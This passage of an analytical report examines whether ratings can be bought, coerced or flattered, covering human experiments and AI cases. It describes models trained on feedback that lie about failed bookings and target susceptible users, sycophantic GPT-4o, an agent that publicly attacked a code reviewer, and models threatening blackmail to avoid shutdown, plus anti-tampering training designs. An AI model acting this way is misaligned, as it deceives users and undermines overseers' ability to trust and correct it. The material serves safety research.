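The share of positive ratings rose from 58% to 75% and then to 91%. A critic of paid reviews would expect this rise, but the counts are tiny. A Fisher exact test comparing the first and last rows gives a probability of about 15% that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. (This is this report's calculation, not Cabral and Li's.) Their regression used all 201 sales and coded positive feedback as 1, silence as 0 and anything else as −1. It gave a statistically significant increase of 0.31 for the $2 rebate and an insignificant one of 0.09 for the $1 rebate.

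Making the rebate conditional on feedback had no visible effect on whether buyers in the experiment left any. In the first phase, a research assistant mistakenly paid the $1 rebates before buyers had left feedback. In the next phase, buyers had to leave feedback to get the money. Each phase included 60 sales, some with a rebate and some without, and in each phase 48 buyers left positive feedback and 12 left none.

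In the published version, *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015), Cabral and Li explain the rebate's effect more by reciprocity, the tendency to return a kindness, than by the financial incentive. A grateful buyer may round up her score without thinking any better of the service, but she may also come to think better of the seller. Cabral and Li did not ask buyers for their private opinions, so their data fit either explanation.

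Some buyers may also have had an honest reason to give a better rating. The drives with a $2 rebate sold for $3.15 on average, so the buyer got back well over half the price. A late drive is arguably a better purchase with the rebate than at full price, and a rating of the whole transaction could reasonably reflect this. The experiment shows that payment probably shifts ratings, but it is much weaker evidence that payment leaves opinions unchanged.

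### A computer that asks about itself

Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that people are polite to computers, as they are to each other, and rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asks the questions. They introduce the claim with the example of an author who phones a reader to ask whether she liked his book. She will probably tell him it was fine, but she may give a less generous answer if a stranger asks.

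*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two experiments on whether people rate a computer more favorably when they answer on that computer. In the first, 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance on the same computer, on an identical computer elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive and less varied ratings than the others. The second experiment found the same with computers that spoke.

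All the participants had worked with the same program, so their opinions of it should have been similar on average however they answered. The difference therefore more likely came from what they were willing to say. But with only 30 people in three conditions, chance differences between the groups could be large, and no participant gave both a polite answer and a private one. Answering on the same machine might also have reminded people of details of the session that the other participants had forgotten.

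Later work suggests this politeness has limits. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to appease or engage an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenged the idea that people treat the two alike. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, repeated the founding study and no longer found that people treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Politeness to a computer may depend on how novel or talkative it is, so results from the 1990s are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

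Other interface features can produce a good rating without relying on politeness. Cabral and Li described in 2012 how the Chinese marketplace Taobao automatically recorded a positive rating for the seller if the seller left feedback and the buyer did not. The seller received this rating whatever the buyer thought.

### Praise, chocolate and cookies

Flattery is the strategy most likely to change both the score and the opinion. In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each person either praise they took to be a response to their performance, praise they knew had nothing to do with it, or generic messages.

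The people who knew the praise carried no information rated the computer and the interaction more highly than those who received generic messages. They also felt better and thought they had performed better. The group that believed the praise was sincere responded similarly on all these measures.

In Fogg and Nass's study, people flattered by a computer also rated their own performance higher, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the idea that their opinions stayed the same. If flattery had only made them more generous toward the computer, they would have had no reason to rate themselves higher. The praise more likely improved their view of the whole session, including themselves. Fogg and Nass did not collect a second, confidential evaluation, so we can't say how much of the increase was a change of opinion.

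The same difficulty arises in experiments that give students food before they evaluate a teacher. In *Fudging the Numbers* (Youmans and Jee, 2007), an experimenter collected course evaluations from six undergraduate discussion groups and offered chocolate to three of them before they filled in the forms. Those three groups gave more positive evaluations. The chocolate did not come from the teacher, so the students owed the teacher no favor in return.

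*Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching* (Hessler et al., 2018) describes a larger experiment on an emergency medicine course. The researchers randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups and gave ten groups free access to chocolate cookies during a session. The teachers and the course material were the same for everyone. Students with cookies rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations higher and the course material 0.66 higher.

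Those effects are large for a bowl of cookies and may be somewhat overstated. Students in one group shared a session and probably a mood, so 20 groups provide less evidence than 118 students tested separately would. Still, politeness toward a host does not easily explain the better marks for the course material. The students may have actually found the material better that afternoon, just as a book can seem better when read on a good day.

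A temporary change of opinion is hard to classify as a change in either report or belief. If the student would give the same course a lower mark a week later, her considered opinion never changed, but she wasn't misreporting her opinion when she filled in the form. Neither experiment included a second survey after the food's effect had worn off, which would have been an easy way to tell a change of mood from a lasting change of opinion.

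### When a paid statement changes the speaker's mind

The studies so far test whether pressure changes the score directly. Pressure might also change the opinion afterwards, because people adjust what they think to match what they have said. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) reported the classic evidence for this in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*.

In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, male students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull work, such as turning pegs on a board a quarter turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of the students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the work had been enjoyable, while a control group told nobody anything. In a later interview that they had reason to think was unrelated, the students rated how enjoyable the work had been on a scale from −5 to 5.

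| Group (20 students each) | Average rating of the work |
|---|---|
| No payment and no false statement | −0.45 |
| $1 for saying it was enjoyable | 1.35 |
| $20 for saying it was enjoyable | −0.05 |

Unlike the eBay experiment on rebates, this experiment measured opinion separately from the paid statement. Both groups of paid students praised the work, but those who received $20 still thought roughly what the control group thought of it, while those who received $1 then said they had rather enjoyed it.

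Festinger explained the result with his theory of cognitive dissonance. A person who believes "the work was boring" and knows "I told someone it was fun" finds the conflict between these thoughts unpleasant. Twenty dollars, a considerable sum for a student in 1959, is a good enough reason for having lied, so a person paid that much doesn't need to change their opinion. A person paid one dollar lacks a good enough reason, so they ease the discomfort by deciding that the work wasn't so bad.

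Applied to ratings, the theory implies that a large bribe would change the score but not the rater's opinion, while a small one, such as a minor favor offered for five stars, would sometimes change both. In the second case, the agent would have caused a false belief about the work through the rater's need for consistency. Whether it had deceived her would depend on whether it intended that result.

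A much larger test has weakened the theory behind this argument. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) reports results from 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The study followed a later version of the design, in which participants write an essay against their own views. The researchers told some participants that they could decline and gave others little choice. A third group could decline but wrote about a neutral topic.

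Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse to write an essay will change their attitude more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had a choice and people who did not, but both groups ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote a neutral essay.

The replication varied choice, not payment, so it did not directly test the comparison between $1 and $20. But choice and low pay are supposed to work for the same reason, because both leave a person without an excuse. With that mechanism in doubt, the claim that a small bribe changes opinions more than a large one rests mainly on an experiment with 20 people in each group. The claim may be true, but this evidence is too weak to base a safeguard on.

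Arguing for a position still seems to move people toward it, whether or not they had much choice, possibly because writing an argument brings to mind points in its favor the writer would not otherwise have considered. If so, a rater who has to justify a bought or forced 5 with a paragraph of praise is more likely to end up believing it than one who only clicks a star. However, "little choice" in these experiments meant an instruction from a researcher, and a person under a serious threat may well resist her own arguments more.

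### Which strategies separate the score from the opinion

People can give scores they don't believe, and in some settings they often do. How much their opinion changes along with the score depends on the strategy.

| Influence on the rater | Evidence about her opinion | Does the score move while the opinion stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of retaliation | Anonymous ratings by the same buyers; known quality in the laboratory | Yes, clearly |
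| Reluctance to harm the person rated | Private answers by the same employers | Yes, clearly |
| Automatic positive rating | None needed, since she reports nothing | Yes, by design |
| Payment | Separate interview in 1959, about a paid statement; none in the rebate experiment | Probably, if the payment is large; uncertain if it is small |
| Politeness to the computer that asks | Comparison with people who answered elsewhere | Sometimes, and perhaps less than in the 1990s |
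| Flattery | None | Only sometimes |
| Food and good mood | None | Only sometimes, and the change may be temporary |

Threats are the clearest case of a rating changing while the rater's opinion stays the same. A buyer who fears a bad rating in return is likely to remember what she really thinks, and on eBay many such buyers said it once it was safe. Flattery is the least clear case, because even the rater finds it hard to separate liking the praise from liking the work. None of these studies tested exhaustion.

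Bribery in the strict sense, a payment that depends on a high score, has been studied less than its importance to the argument would suggest. Cabral and Li paid for feedback whether or not it was favorable, and Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to make a statement to a stranger. A direct test would offer some raters money for a 5 and others nothing, then ask both groups in confidence what they thought of the work, immediately and again some weeks later.

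## Do AI systems pressure, flatter or pay people for approval?

AI systems flatter people, and training them on user ratings can make them do it more. Some have also used guilt, fear or public criticism, but mostly for reasons other than getting a good rating. No AI system in the cases below offered to pay a rater.

How much a case shows about ratings depends on its details. If the system was not seeking a rating, the case shows only that it can put pressure on people. If the rater came to think better of the work, the system may simply have deceived her. If researchers told the system to flatter or threaten, its behavior is weak evidence of what training on ratings would produce.

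### Training a model to earn a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback.

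In each round, the researchers picked out conversations with especially good or bad feedback. They adjusted the model to make the well-received answers more likely and the badly received ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations were of four kinds:

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
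|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Support for the user's wish | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the failure | Claim success, discourage the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience that the simulated user has after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
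| Politics: the user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Training caused most of this behavior. The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

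The simulated users gave ratings, but the researchers did not separately measure the users' opinions of the answers. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce manipulative behavior, but it does not directly show whether that behavior changed the ratings, the opinions or both. We have to infer that from how each tactic worked.

### Which of the learned tactics were lies

In the booking conversations, the model sometimes made a false claim about its own work, saying it had booked a ticket after the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error, so she would think the ticket was booked and rate the work accordingly.

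The same model also tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If this works, the user drops the request and never gives the bad rating that a failed booking would have led to. Such a question can be honest, and although the user may not know that the booking failed, the model has not told her that it succeeded.

A third response was to ask for more details, as if the model had not yet tried to book. Together, these questions suggest that the booking is still under way, even though each may be harmless on its own. This is also deception under the broad definitions that include omissions.

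The therapy conversations are different because the user gets what she asked for. Someone who wants permission to start drinking again may sincerely like an answer that gives it, at least for the moment, so her rating matches her opinion. The model needn't tell her anything false about its work. This is closer to the case of an assistant drawing a user into addictive games than to bribery.

In the advice conversations, the model left out the harms of something the user was considering. If she went ahead, the simulation gave her a good experience, which could raise her ratings of the model's later answers. The effect resembles the experiments in which students who had eaten cookies gave a course better marks. The user gets the benefit whatever score she gives, so it isn't a bribe. Williams and colleagues describe this setup as unrealistic, so it is better evidence of what training can reward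 than of how users behave.

The model could replace one tactic with another. When the researchers had a second language model remove harmful booking conversations from the training data, the model no longer learned to lie about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

Whether any of this was intentional is harder to establish. Williams and colleagues had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to manipulate the user for their own benefit. In rare cases it contained openly harmful reasons. But earlier studies have found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so this reasoning is weak evidence of the intention that most definitions of deception require.

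### Targeting the users who reward it

Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. They gave the model some background on each user before it answered.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did this even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. Training rewards this selectivity because the two groups give their highest ratings to different answers.

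Such a model is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would mostly find good advice.

The result applies more to ordinary users than to paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model before rating it are an exception, because they reveal things about themselves just as users do.

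Williams and colleagues did not train on real users because they thought it would be costly and could be unethical. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which RLHF led models to mislead real annotators about answers to factual and programming questions. The evidence from real raters therefore supports the claim that training can lead models to deceive people for approval, but it doesn't cover pressure or payment.

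The experiment also reveals little about exhaustion, because its conversations lasted only one or two turns, too short to wear anyone down. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and did not make the behavior noticeably worse.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved real users and their ratings. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

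OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These included training on users' clicks, changes to memory and the use of fresher data. The company did not report a test that isolated the effect of the clicks, so it is likely but not certain that training on ratings made the model more flattering.

The tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

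The trial was a poor check on the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training on clicks had taught the model to please users at the expense of good answers, the model would still have done well in the trial, because pleasing users improves those measures.

The episode shows flattery earning approval at a very large scale. OpenAI did not report what users privately thought of the answers, so it is unclear whether they also thought the answers were better.

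### Flattery that makes answers seem better

Flattery extends beyond one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 11 widely used models for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Nobody had instructed the models to flatter, but the study did not test whether training on ratings caused the flattery.

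Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people respond. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had sided against them, then read an AI answer that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

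| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's ability and reliability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Each figure compares people who got the flattering model with people who got the critical one. Participants gave these ratings in a researchers' survey, so they had little reason to be polite to the chatbot. Those who got the flattering model also trusted its abilities more. The flattery therefore probably improved their opinion of the answers, rather than merely rewarding them for a good score.

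Participants also failed to notice the bias. They described the flattering and critical models as objective or fair about equally often. A high score from someone who doesn't notice the bias is more like one won by deception than one won by bribery.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, however, because the researchers told the other model in the live experiment to treat the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism, including unfair criticism. The version published in *Science* under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same main conclusion about people's willingness to repair their relationships.

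### More flattery does not always earn more approval

In a later experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and told two sycophantic versions to validate the user mildly or strongly. The fourth version had no special instructions and served as a baseline for the model's ordinary behavior.

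Naveed and Fain ran automated tests on the four versions. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
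| Objective | 20% | 82% | | |
| Baseline | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version stuck to correct answers far more often, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of the three measures. The baseline was already agreeable enough that more agreement won no further approval from these participants.

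Participants changed their opinion of the policy in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions, so greater persuasion does not explain the higher ratings. This figure measures opinions of a workweek policy or a plastics ban rather than of the assistant's answers. Trust is the study's closest measure of what raters believed about the answers' quality, and it moved in the same direction as satisfaction.

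It is also unclear whether participants were rewarding the assistant's agreement or its tone, because the instructions changed both and Naveed and Fain could not separate them. If the objective version was colder, its lower score for respect may have been accurate. They measured accuracy in different conversations from the ones people rated, so the experiment does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

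*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) offers more direct evidence that too much flattery can lower people's opinion of an answer. Participants saw answers about personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose as answers moved from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the answers became sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues compared only two kinds of answer, so they could not have found a peak between them.

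The experiments suggest that blunt criticism lowers average ratings, but that more and more praise doesn't keep raising them. A system could still earn high ratings from users who like extreme praise without annoying everyone else. Williams and colleagues' model learned to give extreme encouragement only to the few users who rewarded it.

### Guilt, fear and other pressure in conversation

In the largest experiment on pressure, Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to change what people thought about public policy, investments or health supplements, rather than how they rated the model. The 10,101 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, another third talked to a model given only a hidden goal, and the rest read one-sided information cards.

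In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers had instructed it to, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal. The eight tactics included appeals to guilt and fear, social pressure, false promises and false urgency. The 8.8% matters more for predicting how a system might treat raters, because the model used these tactics without being specifically instructed to, even though the researchers had told it not to deceive people or make up information. However, a second AI model counted the tactics, and the goal came from a prompt, not from training on ratings.

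More manipulative tactics did not reliably give the model more influence. On public policy, the version with manipulative instructions and the version with only a goal both changed more opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions more often strengthened beliefs that already agreed with its goal. On health, the version with only a goal strengthened such beliefs less often than the cards did.

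Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behavior. This may be because people resist obvious pressure, or because the model turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as beliefs, but their design mostly prevents them from testing whether pressure can make people do things they don't believe in. After the policy conversations, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, and the researchers always matched the cause to the participant's final opinion. Someone who ended up opposing a policy could sign only a petition against it.

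The other tasks had a similar limitation. Participants could invest a bonus using the strategy they had just settled on, or spend it on a trial of the supplement they had chosen. Anyone who signed, invested or bought was acting on their stated view. This would be a sensible way to test whether people hold their new beliefs strongly enough to act on them. But to detect people who give in while privately disagreeing, as a rater might under a threat, the researchers would have had to offer actions that conflicted with participants' final opinions.

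Participants also rated the model's helpfulness, knowledge and other qualities. Akbulut and colleagues report that the model scored lower on health than on the other topics, but they do not compare its scores with and without manipulative instructions. The study therefore shows that a current model uses pressure to pursue a goal, but not whether pressure improves its ratings.

### An agent that attacked a code reviewer

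In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it. The project requires a person who understands the code to take part in any new contribution, and the agent was working alone.

The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and it accused him of insecurity and prejudice against AI. It also invented some of the details. Shambaugh interpreted the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the agent later apologized.

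The agent wanted approval for its code, not a score that would train it. Shambaugh had rejected the change because of who submitted it, not because of its quality. The agent argued in its post that the code was good, but the post's main effect was to make rejecting the code harmful to him. A reviewer could give in to such pressure without thinking any better of the code.

The post was not quite coercion, though, because the agent published its attack after the rejection without first threatening to. A later reviewer who had read about the incident might still worry about a similar attack, much as eBay buyers worried about retaliation. The post also combined pressure with deception, since readers who believed its invented details would have a false view of Shambaugh.

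It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. The person who ran it came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives their account. The operator said they had set the agent up to fix scientific software as a kind of social experiment, and usually sent it only a few words at a time. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder reported that the operator apologized to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him.

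The operator also shared the file of instructions that gave the agent its personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that was not to back down when it was right. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its few rules was not to be unpleasant. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

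Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He pointed out that the agent had been active for 59 hours straight and had produced long posts faster than a person could write them by hand. But nobody has verified the operator's story, and there are no public logs of what the operator told the agent.

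The incident is not evidence that training on ratings produces this behavior. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the post. The personality file is at least as good an explanation as training on ratings. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported an agent pressing a maintainer to accept code.

AI systems have used plainer threats for other purposes. Shambaugh recalls that in tests at the AI company Anthropic in 2025, models tried to avoid a shutdown by threatening to expose extramarital affairs. Anthropic described the scenarios as contrived and extremely unlikely. The tests show that a language model can find a person's weak point and use it in a threat, which is most of what it would need to coerce a rater. But the models made these threats to keep running, so the tests don't show that a model would do the same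 for a better score.

### Why these experiments were unlikely to produce bribes

The lack of bribery in these cases is weak evidence that AI systems would not try it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model had no money and almost no time to do the user a favor before the conversation ended. Training also relied on chance variation in the model's answers to find better-rated behavior, so it could not have reinforced offers of payment unless the model had happened to make some.

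The other experiments left even less room for payment. Cheng and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain, both set the assistants' behavior through instructions, so the assistants could not learn what else might improve their ratings. Of the eight tactics Akbulut and colleagues counted, only false promises resembled an offer, and a sincere offer would not have counted as a false promise.

An agent that works for someone over several weeks has more favors to offer in exchange for a good rating. It can do extra chores, put her tasks ahead of other people's or, if it controls a budget, spend money on her. It also has time to learn which favors she rewards with a better score.

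## Do measures against deception also stop bribery and pressure?

A safeguard that keeps raters from forming false beliefs about an agent's work won't stop a rater from knowingly giving poor work a high score in return for a favor. Some training methods try to prevent both deception and bribery by removing the agent's reason to influence the rater at all. How well they work depends on which variable the designers protect and on whether the rater learns of a bribe from what she is rating.

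### Removing one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe how to train an agent that gains nothing by influencing a chosen part of its environment. They call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say which values of it are good, and if an agent that sets out to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Designers need not write a reward for having the right beliefs. They train the agent as if its actions could not change them:

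1. They draw a causal influence diagram and mark the delicate variables.
2. They cut the arrows through which the agent's action reaches those variables.
3. They choose a baseline, meaning the values the delicate variables would take if the agent followed some harmless default. They can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the variables usually change, or keep the present values.
4. For each possible action, they calculate the reward it would earn with the delicate variables at the baseline and everything else responding to the action.
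5. They train the agent to maximize that calculated reward.

Suppose Z stands for the delicate variables, a for an action and ā for the default action. An ordinary agent maximizes U(a, Z_a), while a path-specific agent maximizes U(a, Z_ā). Since Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the path-specific agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In the paper's small test case, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every action as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, an agent trained to evaluate its actions as if its payments had no effect on raters would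 have no reason to bribe them, but it could still benefit from a bribe someone else paid.

A second test used a simulated recommender system whose users grew fonder of whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their tastes without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed tastes a little. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A rater's patience may not be stable in this sense, because if good answers tend to be long, an agent will tire her even when it has nothing to gain from doing so.

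### Choosing what to hold fixed

The following example is the author's own and uses the earlier rule r = b + t/2. The rater begins with b = 2 and no payment. The agent can take one of three actions, none of which costs it anything. It can do better work, which raises b by 1; lie about the work, which raises b by 2; or offer t = 4 per star, which leaves b unchanged and adds 2 to the score.

| What the designers hold fixed | Gain from better work | Gain from the lie | Gain from the bribe |
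|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Belief about quality | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected payment | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who worries about deception would naturally treat the rater's belief as the delicate variable. Neither the lie nor better work then earns any reward, because both raise the score only by improving what the rater thinks. Bribery still earns a reward, so in this case the safeguard against deception makes bribery relatively more attractive, increasing its advantage over better work from 1 to 2.

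Holding the expected payment fixed removes the gain from bribery but leaves lying as the best strategy. If both variables are fixed, the agent has no reason to prefer good work to bad.

Designers can do better by cutting individual arrows. In the diagram of the rating chain, the agent affects the rater's belief both through the quality of the work and directly, through what it tells her. Cutting the direct arrows and the arrow to expected payment, while keeping the route through quality, would give gains of 1, 0 and 0, which is what the developer wants. Step 4 is difficult, though, because somebody has to calculate what the rater would have believed if the work had improved and the agent had told her nothing misleading. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list beliefs among things that are hard to observe, and note that experiments alone generally cannot identify path-specific effects that extend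 over several time steps. The agent would also get no credit for an honest explanation that cleared up a misunderstanding.

### A deception check that keeps honest signals

Sahbane and colleagues met the same difficulty in a second game. A target bets on a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Only the signaller sees X, and it sends the target one of the three numbers. The signaller earns something when the target bets correctly, but in one round out of ten it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2). An honest signaller always sends X, while a deceptive one sends the wrong number in those rounds. Because those rounds are rare, the target still does best by following the signal.

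Sahbane and colleagues trained one signaller with a path-specific objective that cut its influence on the target's decision. The signaller did not deceive, but it also had nothing to gain from telling the truth, so it learned nothing and its messages gave the target no information about X.

They trained another signaller with a shield. The shield starts with a policy that the designers know to be honest. It then calculates a policy that earns more reward, checks it in every possible situation, and adopts it only if it never deceives the target. The shielded signaller learned the best honest policy. The shield is more selective than the path-specific objective because it still lets the signaller influence the target truthfully.

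In the rating example, this selectivity favors bribery. Suppose the check tests the proposition "the work deserves a 4". The lie makes the rater believe it, so the shield rejects the lie. She also gives a 4 after the bribe, but once the model includes the payment, the behavioral test doesn't count her score as a belief that the work deserves a 4, so the check finds no deception. Because the bribe scores one star more than better work, the shield adopts it, and a developer who relied on this shield would have trained the agent to bribe.

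Entering more propositions would expose empty promises and bluffs, but a genuine offer would still pass. Naming the developer as the target would help only if the agent intends to influence her decision, and an agent that cares only about the score may not intend to.

The method isn't specific to deception, so designers could also give the shield a different test, such as whether the rater would have given the same score without the offer. But the method requires a policy already known to be safe, and Sahbane and colleagues' version examines every situation that can arise, which is practical only in very small games. They also assumed that the target's policy never changes.

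### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Another approach leaves the agent free to influence the rater but changes which action gets credit for the rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the rater how much she approves of the other. Training uses her answer only to make the action she rated more or less likely. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt interpret this as a path-specific objective whose baseline is a second sample from the agent's own policy.

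The guarantee depends on an assumption about how tampering works. If the true approval of the queried action k is d, the agent observes

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s,

where c_s depends on the state of the world s but not on k. Tampering, in other words, shifts every score by the same amount. A payment per star fits this description, since under the rule r = b + t/2 a payment of 4 adds 2 to any score, up to the top of the scale.

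Suppose an agent can either work or set up a payment of 4 per star for whatever the rater scores next. Without payment she would approve of working at 3 and of paying her at 2, because she thinks bribery is wrong. (These numbers are also the author's own.)

| Action carried out | Her score if asked about working | Her score if asked about paying her |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 3 | 2 |
| Paying her | 5 | 4 |

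In ordinary training, the rater always scores the action the agent has just taken. Training therefore compares the 3 for working with the 4 for paying, and reinforces payment. Decoupled approval compares the two columns instead. If the agent takes each action half the time, working averages 4 and paying averages 3. Payment raises both columns equally, so the one-star difference between the honest ratings remains.

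A threat that forces a 5 regardless of the question violates the assumption, but the method can still work. If threatening replaces paying in the table and both scores in the bottom row become 5, working still scores higher, 4 to 3.5. If the threat is always in force, however, every score is 5 and the agent has nothing to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated room where agents collect apples and can corrupt their feedback by moving blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

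| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving blocks, so its 6% is probably a fair estimate of how often agents move them by accident. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to that level. Most of the reduction came from using approval and considering one step at a time, and decoupling accounted for the fall from 18% to 6%. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

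The supervisor in these experiments was a program that scored actions accurately and ignored tampering. The results therefore support decoupling as a defense against an agent interfering with the feedback process, but they provide little evidence about whether it protects a person from being swayed by what the agent says.

An offer inside the rated text is one of those things. Suppose a rater judges an answer that ends with a promise to do her chores in return for five stars. She reads the promise every time she rates that answer, whatever the agent did in the meantime. Only that answer gets the extra stars, which breaks the assumption, and training reinforces the answer. Flattery inside an answer has the same effect. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a closely related gap involving "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. They consider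 their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still work if agents rarely select such actions, but they have not proved it.

### Approval before the action

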